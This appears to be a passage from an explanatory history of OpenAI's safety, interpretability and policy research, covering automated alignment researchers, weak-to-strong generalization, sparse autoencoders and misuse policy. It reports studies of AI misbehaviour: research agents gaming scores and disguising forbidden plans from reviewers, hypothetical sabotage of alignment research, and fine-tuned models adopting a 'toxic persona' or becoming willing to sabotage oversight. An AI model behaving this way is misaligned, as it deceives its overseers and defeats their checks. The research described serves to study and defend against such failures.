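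The experiment measures how badly a reward model copies its raters. Because the gold model is right by definition, the experiment can't measure what happens when the raters are wrong, which was the problem the Alignment team worried about most.

### The plan of August 2022

On 24 August 2022, Leike, Schulman and Wu set out a three-part plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. OpenAI would train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research. InstructGPT belonged to the first part, and the work on books and critiques to the second. The third was still a goal.

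The authors said that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became. As a more practical approach, they proposed building a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people and having it look for the solution. Researchers would spend less time producing ideas and more time reviewing the system's. Leike called such a system a "minimum viable product" for alignment, or alignment MVP, after the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. According to the definition quoted in *What is OpenAI's alignment research agenda?*, it had to be aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

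The team inherited much of this plan. RLHF came from the Reflection team, and the idea that models should help people judge other models came from the 2018 proposals, one of which was Leike's.

Christiano's proposals were meant to let people supervise more and more capable systems, with each generation helping to oversee the next. Leike's later plan needed this kind of oversight to work only until AI could do alignment research about as well as the people at OpenAI. AI would then work on the harder problems, and people would check the results.

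In exchange, the team gave up on finding a method it could trust at any level of capability before building the systems. Christiano continued that search at the Alignment Research Center. The team also seems to have published less about splitting up tasks and holding debates between people after 2021, although a critique resembles one side of a debate.

### Could people trust the first automated researcher?

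Critics considered this plan circular because OpenAI would need to solve alignment to build the tool that was supposed to solve it. A system that can do useful alignment research has to understand how AI systems go wrong and how researchers catch them. If the system isn't already aligned, that knowledge is dangerous, and the system could produce deliberately flawed research.

Defenders replied that the first such system didn't have to be superintelligent or safe at every level of ability. The August 2022 statement argued that a narrower system with human-level skill in the relevant fields would be enough, and should be easier to align than one much smarter than people. It conceded that this might be wrong, and that the least capable system able to help might already be too dangerous. No such system existed yet, so the team could hardly have settled the question in advance.

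In 2023 Leike gave 80,000 Hours a more general reason for optimism, which was that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks people care about, including alignment research. If so, a person can use an assistant without trusting it completely, just as a mathematician can accept a stranger's proof after checking each step. The Superalignment team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to test whether its methods would detect them.

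This answers the worry about bad research only when reviewers can recognise it as bad. The critique study, which Leike co-wrote, listed as a limitation that evaluating an answer is not always easier than producing one. Its example was how to solve climate change, which leads to hard questions in economics, which lead back to predictions about the climate. Alignment research has many questions like that. If a researcher predicts that a training method will still work on a much more capable model, reviewers may have no such model to test the prediction on.

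Leike himself had raised a different objection in March 2022, that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might accelerate AI progress more than alignment. Most experimental alignment work involves the same tasks as other machine learning research, such as writing code, running experiments and reading results. He thought that by the time AI could automate alignment work, it might already be automating the other research too. His argument about evaluation doesn't answer this objection, because capabilities research is even easier to evaluate, by checking whether the new model scores higher. The Superalignment team's reserved share of computing power partly answered it by guaranteeing alignment some use of any automated researchers, but did nothing to slow the rest of the company down.

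Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the team aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. He especially wanted to hire machine learning researchers and engineers who had done little alignment work. Their skill at running experiments suited the team's experimental programme, but capabilities teams wanted people with the same skills.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

Critiques and splitting up tasks both aim to improve what the supervisor can see. In December 2023, the Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied what happens when the supervision stays poor. Nobody could test this with people supervising a superhuman model, so the team used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

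A large model trained on a small model's answers might learn to repeat the small model's mistakes. But the large model may already have most of the ability the task requires, in which case the answers only have to show it which task to do. Similarly, a student fluent in French can learn from a poor teacher that the exercise is to translate, without copying the teacher's grammar.

The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and recorded its score. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The share of the gap that the large model recovers is:

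$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of questions right. The large model gets 90 percent right when trained on correct labels and 75 percent when trained on the small model's labels, so it has recovered $(75 - 60)/(90 - 60)$, or half, of the gap. If it had copied the small model exactly, it would have scored 60 percent and recovered nothing.

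Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% |
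| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last | Clear gains, mostly for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations, without the ratings | About 10 to 20 points more |

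The large student models almost always outperformed their supervisors, which was not obvious beforehand. Larger students were also less likely than smaller ones to repeat the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them.

The method did worst on the task in the bottom row, which matters most for alignment because it is the task of a reward model. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first, then got worse before finishing its first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new methods.

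The best result came from rewarding a model for sticking to its own answers, which helps when the model is right and its supervisor is wrong. Researchers can check which was right on a benchmark, but they couldn't do so with a superhuman model. If that model were confidently wrong about what people want, the same method would make it harder to correct.

Burns and colleagues named two other ways in which their test was probably too easy. Future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may easily copy human errors, whereas GPT-4 had not been trained specifically to imitate small models. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for abilities that no person has.

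*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches some of the same conclusions through mathematical analysis. It traces the method's main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to overtraining on its labels. The first limit is hard to overcome in the original problem, where people are the supervisors, because they can become much better supervisors only with the kind of help the team had studied before.

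### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team five months after the weak-to-strong study, but research on automating alignment continued elsewhere. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of that study's primary authors, moved to Anthropic and worked there on a fairly direct test of Leike's idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, making things up, giving in to users who try to get around the rules, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

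Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

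The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, as a fraction, much like the gap recovered in the weak-to-strong study. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall. This made it harder to score well by concentrating on a single test.

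The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience and covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favored the agents. The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of them helped by luck. The costs may be more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company can afford to have agents try many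 mediocre ideas.

The agents don't seem to have been very inventive. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from earlier research. In one run without the survey of earlier work, they closed 21 percent of the distance instead of 29 percent. But starting them with a human researcher's idea made no measurable difference.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is close to what Leike had wanted, with one generation of AI helping to align the next. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of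 simulated conversation used for the final score. A better test would use different situations and take place after the model had gone through more training for other purposes.

Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of agents cheating among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but several tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Claude Opus 4.8, which also ran the agents, confirmed the cases, so the count excludes any cheating it missed.

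These results weaken the claim that AI has to be dangerously capable before it can contribute anything to alignment. They do much less to address Leike's worry about speed. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. They expect that more serious faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. They also expect that capabilities could then improve faster than alignment, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

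The largest limitation of Chen and colleagues' experiment is that every fault came with a benchmark. Irving, who ran OpenAI's human-feedback team before Christiano, and three co-authors argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research has no such test. Even without sabotage, they argue, an AI that is trying to help could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Its developers would then release a misaligned model believing they had aligned it. Leike had counted on human reviewers, with help from AI, to catch such errors. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers could, because Chen and colleagues relied on benchmarks to decide what worked.

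## What happened to interpretability research after its leader left?

Leike told Filan in July 2023 that interpretability research was worth doing because looking inside an AI system might reveal whether it is honest when a reviewer can't tell from its work. He wanted a check that OpenAI didn't also use for training, so that a model couldn't simply learn to pass it. But OpenAI had lost most of its capacity for this research more than two years earlier. It had found a successor for Christiano within weeks, while Olah's programme mostly stopped.

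### What Olah's group had built

In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) opened a series of articles on "circuits" in the online journal Distill. All six authors worked at OpenAI: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. They wanted to study a neural network one small part at a time, the way biologists study an organism through its cells.

They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of features, each corresponding to a direction in a layer, which is often a single neuron but can be a particular mixture of several. The second was that the weights between features form circuits, small computations that a person can read. The third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

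Their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves. The group generated images that made these neurons fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one detector, it gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a curve detector from simpler ones placed along the curve. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. This was a demanding test because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

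Other neurons were much harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has 25 possible connections to untangle. Olah and his colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such neurons into pure features or to train networks that don't mix meanings, and OpenAI's researchers eventually tried both.

The group also built a public website, described in OpenAI's *Microscope*, that showed what activates each neuron in several well-known image-recognition networks. Schubert, Petrov and Carter did most of the work. Looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes, so outsiders could quickly check a claim such as "this car detector combines a wheel detector and a window detector".

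### The CLIP paper of March 2021

The group's best-known work after Olah left was *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh, Olah and colleagues, published on 4 March 2021. The paper examined CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. One of CLIP's neurons responded to a photograph of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

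The researchers could use their findings to predict CLIP's mistakes. A neuron for finance responded to both piggy banks and the text "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* also reports harmful associations, including a "Middle East" neuron linked to terrorism. But the researchers never found a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs of the city. They suspected that the model stored this information in a more complicated way that studying neurons one at a time would miss.

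By then half of the *Zoom In* authors seem to have left OpenAI. The byline of Goh and colleagues lists Carter at Observable, a company that makes data visualisation software, and gives no employer for Olah or Schubert. The missing employer doesn't prove that Schubert had left, but the other five authors are all listed at OpenAI.

| Author of *Zoom In* | Employer given in March 2021 | Later interpretability work |
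|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | None | Anthropic |
| Shan Carter | Observable | Anthropic, by April 2024 |
| Ludwig Schubert | None | Unknown |
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | OpenAI papers of 2023 and 2024 |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | OpenAI paper of 2023 |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | Unknown |

Carter reappears as a co-author with Olah and Henighan in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

OpenAI also had an obvious candidate to replace Olah. Goh had discovered the multimodal neurons and led the CLIP study, and Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) called him OpenAI's lead researcher on Clarity, the name of Olah's old team. But Olah had mentored every member of the team through the project and written part of the paper. ML Anthology's *Olah, Chris* also lists him as a co-author of several more Distill articles by members of the group from 2021, on subjects such as curve circuits. The papers of early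 2021 therefore don't show that the team could start something new without him.

### Why did the work stop?

Hilton reported in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped and that most of Olah's former colleagues still there had moved on to other subjects. He listed seven OpenAI teams whose work seemed useful for reducing existential risk, and none was an interpretability team. His account was unflattering to his employer, so it is probably accurate, but he didn't say why the research had stopped.

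Olah's departure is the best-supported explanation for the group's decline. The timing fits, and the credits on the CLIP paper show how much the others relied on him. Losing Carter, and probably Schubert, made things worse because they had built many of the group's tools. But the loss of a leader can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano's team also lost its leader and kept going under a new one.

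Hilton's statement is good evidence that people changed jobs within the company, but not that anyone ordered them to. In his opinion, OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely left particular research directions to the researchers. Goh, Cammarata and Petrov may have been reassigned, or may have preferred to work on something else after Olah left.

There is much less evidence that OpenAI's leaders decided interpretability wasn't worth the money. On the day the CLIP paper came out, Sutskever argued for interpretability in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021). He said that without understanding how networks work, researchers could not know whether the networks had vulnerabilities that testing would miss.

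Leike was more ambivalent. He told Filan in 2023 that interpretability was "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment. He thought there was a good chance of aligning models by studying only their behaviour, and he couldn't see how understanding their internals would be enough to align a superintelligence. Yet he also said it would be crazy not to try, because researchers can measure every neuron in a neural network exactly and change any value they like. He said the field had no "slam dunk results" on language models. If he already held these views in 2021, he may have had little reason to look for a replacement for Olah while his own team had customers waiting for InstructGPT. This is a guess, though, and he made these remarks when he was funding interpretability research again.

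Most likely the programme depended on Olah, and nobody with the authority to hire a replacement made it a priority. The programme could have lapsed without anyone deciding to close it.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Interpretability research restarted on 9 May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Olah's group had spent thousands of hours examining neurons by hand, which isn't practical for a model with hundreds of thousands of them. The new project used GPT-4 to examine the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

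The procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads some text along with the neuron's response to each token, and writes a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
2. **Simulate.** Using only that description, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of a text.
3. **Score.** The researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real responses. The closer the match, the higher the score.

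Suppose GPT-4 explains a neuron as "references to Canada". Given the sentence "She flew from Toronto to Paris", it would predict a strong response to "Toronto" and none to "Paris". If the real neuron responds to both, the explanation's score falls, and a better explanation might be "names of cities".

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that by GPT-4's estimate they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models, which are the ones that matter for safety. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples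 and revised its explanations.

An inaccurate explanation could still score well. One neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" got a high score. The 2023 study *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the published explanations more strictly, checking whether a neuron fired on everything its explanation covered and nothing else, and whether changing the neuron affected how GPT-2 handled the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A company using these explanations to catch a dishonest model would be examining neurons that may have nothing to do with the dishonesty.

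William Saunders and Jeff Wu, who led the project, both came from alignment work. Wu had been on the Reflection team, and Saunders was the first author of the critiques study. Neither had co-written *Zoom In* or the CLIP paper. But two of Olah's former colleagues also contributed. The idea came from Cammarata, who first showed that GPT-4 could explain neurons, and Goh was among the ten authors.

### How long was the gap?

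Twenty-six months passed between the CLIP paper and the neuron-explanation paper. Counting from Olah's exit in December 2020 instead makes it about 29.

These figures overstate how long OpenAI had no interpretability project, because papers come out well after the research begins. Leike told Filan that work on automated explanations started in 2022. If the old programme ended with the CLIP paper, the pause lasted between ten months and a little under two years, depending on when in 2022 the new work began. It may have been longer if the CLIP research was mostly finished before Olah left, or shorter if members of his team were still working on the other Distill articles after March. Hilton also wrote that *most* of the research had stopped, so a few people may have continued without publishing.

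Publication dates don't show how large OpenAI's interpretability programme was or what competitors did in the meantime. At Anthropic, Olah's new group had moved from image networks to language models. In 2023 it published an influential method for separating mixed-up neurons into features. Carter, Henighan, Amanda Askell and Nicholas Joseph, who had all worked at OpenAI, were among the co-authors. OpenAI later built on Anthropic's design when it worked on the same problem.

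### Finding features in GPT-4

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. This was the "unfolding" that Olah's group had hoped for in 2020. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made such networks easier to train and applied one to GPT-4. Their version works as follows:

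$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one token, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a fixed offset. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns $x$ into a score for each possible feature, or "latent". TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds a direction for each latent, and it sums these directions, weighted by the remaining scores, to give $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

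If five latents score 4.0, 0.3, 2.5, 0.1 and 1.2, and $k = 2$, the autoencoder keeps only the first and third. Researchers hope that because it can use so few latents at a time, each will come to represent a single concept.

Anthropic's version used a penalty instead of a fixed limit. The penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values, pushes most latents to zero but also shrinks the rest. In the simplest case, where a single latent should equal $a$, training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 1, the latent settles at 3.5, which understates how strongly the feature is present. TopK doesn't need the penalty, so it avoids this error.

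Large autoencoders also waste much of their capacity on "dead" latents, which have stopped firing. In tests without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died. To reduce this, Gao and his colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7 percent of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

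To test how much the autoencoder had captured, the researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal state with the reconstruction and ran the model. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. An older measure would have scored the same result at 98.2 percent, because it compares the reconstruction with deleting that part of the state entirely, which almost any reconstruction would improve on. The features therefore left out much of what GPT-4 had learned. Many of them also still responded to more than one thing, and the researchers had used passages of only 64 tokens, perhaps too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

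Leo Gao, who had led the reward-model study of 2022, did most of the work on the paper, and Wu managed the core researchers. Goh was the only author from Olah's 2020 team, and he made an important contribution by suggesting TopK. The paper came out in June 2024, after Leike and Sutskever had left, and Gao and colleagues thanked David Farhi for supporting them after the two departures.

OpenAI's new interpretability team kept publishing, although some outsiders had assumed that it wouldn't last either. Six months before the team published again, a university course page, *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, December 2024), called it "departed but not forgotten".

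### Persona features and sparse circuits

Outside researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) built on this finding and reported the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When trained on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

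To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. They then added each latent's direction to the original model's internal state to see whether this alone made it misbehave, and ten stood out.

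The strongest feature represented what the researchers called a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made a normal GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the badly trained models behave much better. The bad training seems to have taught the model to play a type of character it had already learned from its original training text, which would explain why bad training about cars affected its answers about money. The researchers found further evidence in reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers. Before answering, a few of them wrote that they had a "bad boy persona".

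About 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to repair a model that had learned to write insecure code. In some cases the persona latent also revealed the problem before ordinary testing did, which is what Leike had wanted from interpretability. Studying neurons in GPT-2 could not have done this for OpenAI's current models. But the researchers already knew which models they had trained to misbehave, and they chose the latents that best explained the misbehaviour. It would be harder to find a fault that nobody suspects. Bad training also had a weaker effect in realistic conditions. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

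Researchers at the University of Bonn have since found similar features in four models from other developers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports that strengthening single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62 percent, while weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These findings make it much less likely that the persona result was peculiar to GPT-4o or OpenAI's methods.

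In November 2025, OpenAI tried the other remedy from *Zoom In*. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Dan Mossing and colleagues trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They could then trace the whole circuit for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark in a line of code. These models take much more computing power to train than ordinary models of the same ability, so for now they are better for studying circuits than for building products.

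It isn't clear who leads the programme now. Mossing is the most likely candidate, since he worked on the neuron-explanation project in 2023 and is the contact for the persona paper, but that doesn't establish that he runs the team. *Zoom In* had six authors, none of whom worked on either of the 2025 papers.

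## How were policy research and deployment safety rebuilt?

Policy research lost its leader, Jack Clark, in the same month that interpretability lost its own. Clark and two colleagues went to Anthropic, but Miles Brundage, Girish Sastry, Gretchen Krueger and Sandhini Agarwal stayed, and they had enough experience to carry on. The work changed more than the staff did. Clark's team had mostly studied what OpenAI should publish. Once the API opened, OpenAI had to decide who could use a model and for what, and this would continue for as long as it sold access.

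### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI can't take back a model that people have downloaded, so Clark's team released GPT-2 in stages and checked for problems after each one. The 355-million-parameter version followed in May, the 774-million one in August and the full 1.5-billion one in November.

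*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) described what OpenAI had learned during the delay, when researchers at four universities and institutes studied the model. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 of the version already public, which was an argument for releasing it. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions.

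OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full GPT-2 model's text about 95 percent of the time, and warned that this wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone. Suppose one post in a hundred comes from GPT-2 and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of both GPT-2 and human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 written by GPT-2 but also 495 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

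Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's danger to get attention. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size version, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model of that size from the public for only about six months. It's hard to say how much this helped, since a lack of misuse could mean either that the caution worked or that the model posed little danger.

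Because customers could reach GPT-3 only through the API, OpenAI could cut off a user who broke the rules, which it could not do with GPT-2. But it also became responsible for monitoring customers it had a financial reason to keep.

### Who did what after Clark left

By August 2022 several groups shared the work that Clark and Daniela Amodei had overseen.

| Group | Known leader or members | Work |
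|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Miles Brundage, at OpenAI since 2018 | AI's risks, misuse and social effects |
| Governance team, within policy research | Probably Richard Ngo (from 2021) and Daniel Kokotajlo (from 2022) | Strategy for avoiding existential risk |
| Public policy | Anna Makanju, apparently from 2021 | Relations with governments |
| Trust and Safety | Dave Willner, February 2022 to July 2023 | Usage rules and their enforcement |
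| Applied Safety | Leader unclear | Safeguards in products |

Brundage came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had helped write the GPT-2 study. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that his remit shrank over the years from methods for testing AI safety and national and international governance to only preparations for superhuman AI. Meyer compares this to "getting layered", Silicon Valley's term for when a company hires senior people above or beside early employees.

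Hilton wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that the Governance team advised OpenAI's leaders on avoiding existential risk. Ngo, a former DeepMind safety researcher, apparently led a "futures" subteam, which may have been the Governance team under another name or a part of it. Kokotajlo, who joined the same subteam, had already written a well-known forecast of AI progress up to 2026. Both men thought AI might be catastrophic, so hiring them brought that view back into policy work after the 2020–2021 departures. But they were advisers, and Hilton doesn't mention the team having a vote on releases.

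Makanju had been a national security official under Barack Obama and had worked on policy at Facebook and at SpaceX's Starlink. OpenAI hired her to oversee its first outreach to governments in Washington and abroad. This included lobbying, which sometimes conflicted with what the researchers were finding. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in September 2022 over its draft AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The company replied that policymakers had asked for its views. The argument about GPT-3 was defensible, since much of the risk does depend on the use, but a law based on it would put more of the burden on OpenAI's customers.

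Willner had helped write Facebook's first content rules and later worked at Airbnb. He ran Trust and Safety, which policed the use of OpenAI's products, but Hilton listed Applied Safety separately, and it isn't clear that Willner ever ran both. He left in July 2023, saying that he wanted more time with his young family. OpenAI said that Mira Murati, the executive responsible for launching products, would directly manage his team for the time being. That year Lilian Weng, a researcher who had led OpenAI's applied AI work, began combining the scattered work on safeguards into one group called Safety Systems.

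Sandhini Agarwal is a clearer link between the old policy team and the new groups than any of the recruits. Her exact start date is unclear, but she was at OpenAI by May 2020, when she co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and analysed the model's social biases for it. In 2021 she was the first author of a study of CLIP's likely social effects, with Clark and Brundage among her co-authors. She later worked on the GPT-4 system card and led safety teams. She left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

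### Learning from misuse

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, was the first thorough account of what the new groups had learned. In it, Brundage, Katie Mayer, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues admitted that OpenAI had prepared for the wrong problems. It had worried most about political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3.

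This is good evidence for Murati's case for learning from careful releases, since study before the launch had not put fake medicine near the top of the list. It is weaker evidence about influence operations, because a competent propagandist would try to avoid detection and OpenAI could count only the people it caught.

Brundage and his colleagues also described the precautions OpenAI took while it was learning. It started with small groups of users, reviewed proposed applications, capped the amount of text a customer could generate and ran trials before allowing riskier uses such as very long texts. Each measure reduced the harm one bad customer could do before someone noticed.

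In June 2022 OpenAI turned some of this into shared principles with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that also sold language models. Under the principles, providers should forbid harmful uses and enforce the ban, reduce accidental harm by testing models and documenting their weaknesses, and consult widely. Anthropic publicly supported the principles, so the 2020–2021 departures hadn't prevented it and OpenAI from cooperating on policy. But the principles included no outside body to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

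They also promised to treat everyone in the supply chain with respect, including the people who review a model's outputs. Seven months later Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI's contractor Sama had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter. Sama had ended that work before OpenAI signed the principles, but the promise covered this kind of labour, and the public learned about the pay from a journalist.

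### Two studies of what language models might do

OpenAI continued its disinformation work with outside partners. In October 2021 it worked with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Internet Observatory to hold a workshop for 30 specialists. Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues (2023) expanded on the results in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*.

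The researchers expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, so more groups could afford it. Investigators often catch propagandists because they paste the same message everywhere, but with a language model they could produce many different versions. The researchers identified four points where someone could intervene. Developers can build models whose text is easier to detect, or restrict who gets access to them. Social media companies can limit how the text spreads, and the public can learn to doubt it. The researchers judged each measure by whether it was technically and politically possible, how much it would help and what harm it might do, and concluded that none would solve the problem alone.

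The forecast looks partly right so far. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert campaigns originating in Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models to write and translate posts. Writing had become cheaper, as the researchers expected, but the campaigns had gained little audience from using the models.

The second study asked which jobs language models could affect. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock used a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into more than 19,000 tasks. They called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time a person needed for it without making the result worse. Some tasks needed only the model, and others needed extra software built around it, such as a program that searches a company's files. Their main measure counted the second kind at half weight:

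$$\beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2$$

Here $E_1$ is the share of an occupation's tasks that the model alone could speed up, and $E_2$ is the share that would need extra software. If a job has 20 tasks, three of the first kind and ten of the second, then $\beta$ is $0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 40 percent.

By this measure, about 80 percent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 percent had jobs in which at least half were. The model could speed up about 15 percent of all tasks alone, and between 47 and 56 percent with extra software. People in better-paid jobs were generally more exposed.

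These numbers estimate what a model could speed up, not how many people will lose their jobs, because a worker who finishes a report in half the time might write twice as many. They also depend on the judgment of the people who labelled the tasks, most of whom knew OpenAI's models well from rating their outputs but had never done the jobs in question. GPT-4's labels mostly matched theirs, but both could easily be wrong in the same way about what a surveyor does, for example.

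The result also depends heavily on the weight given to software. In the version published in *Science* in 2024, the researchers estimated that a simple language model could affect over half the tasks in 1.8 percent of jobs, while a model with current and likely future software could do so in just over 46 percent. A sales department could quote the higher figure, but the study reported both.

### The testing behind GPT-4

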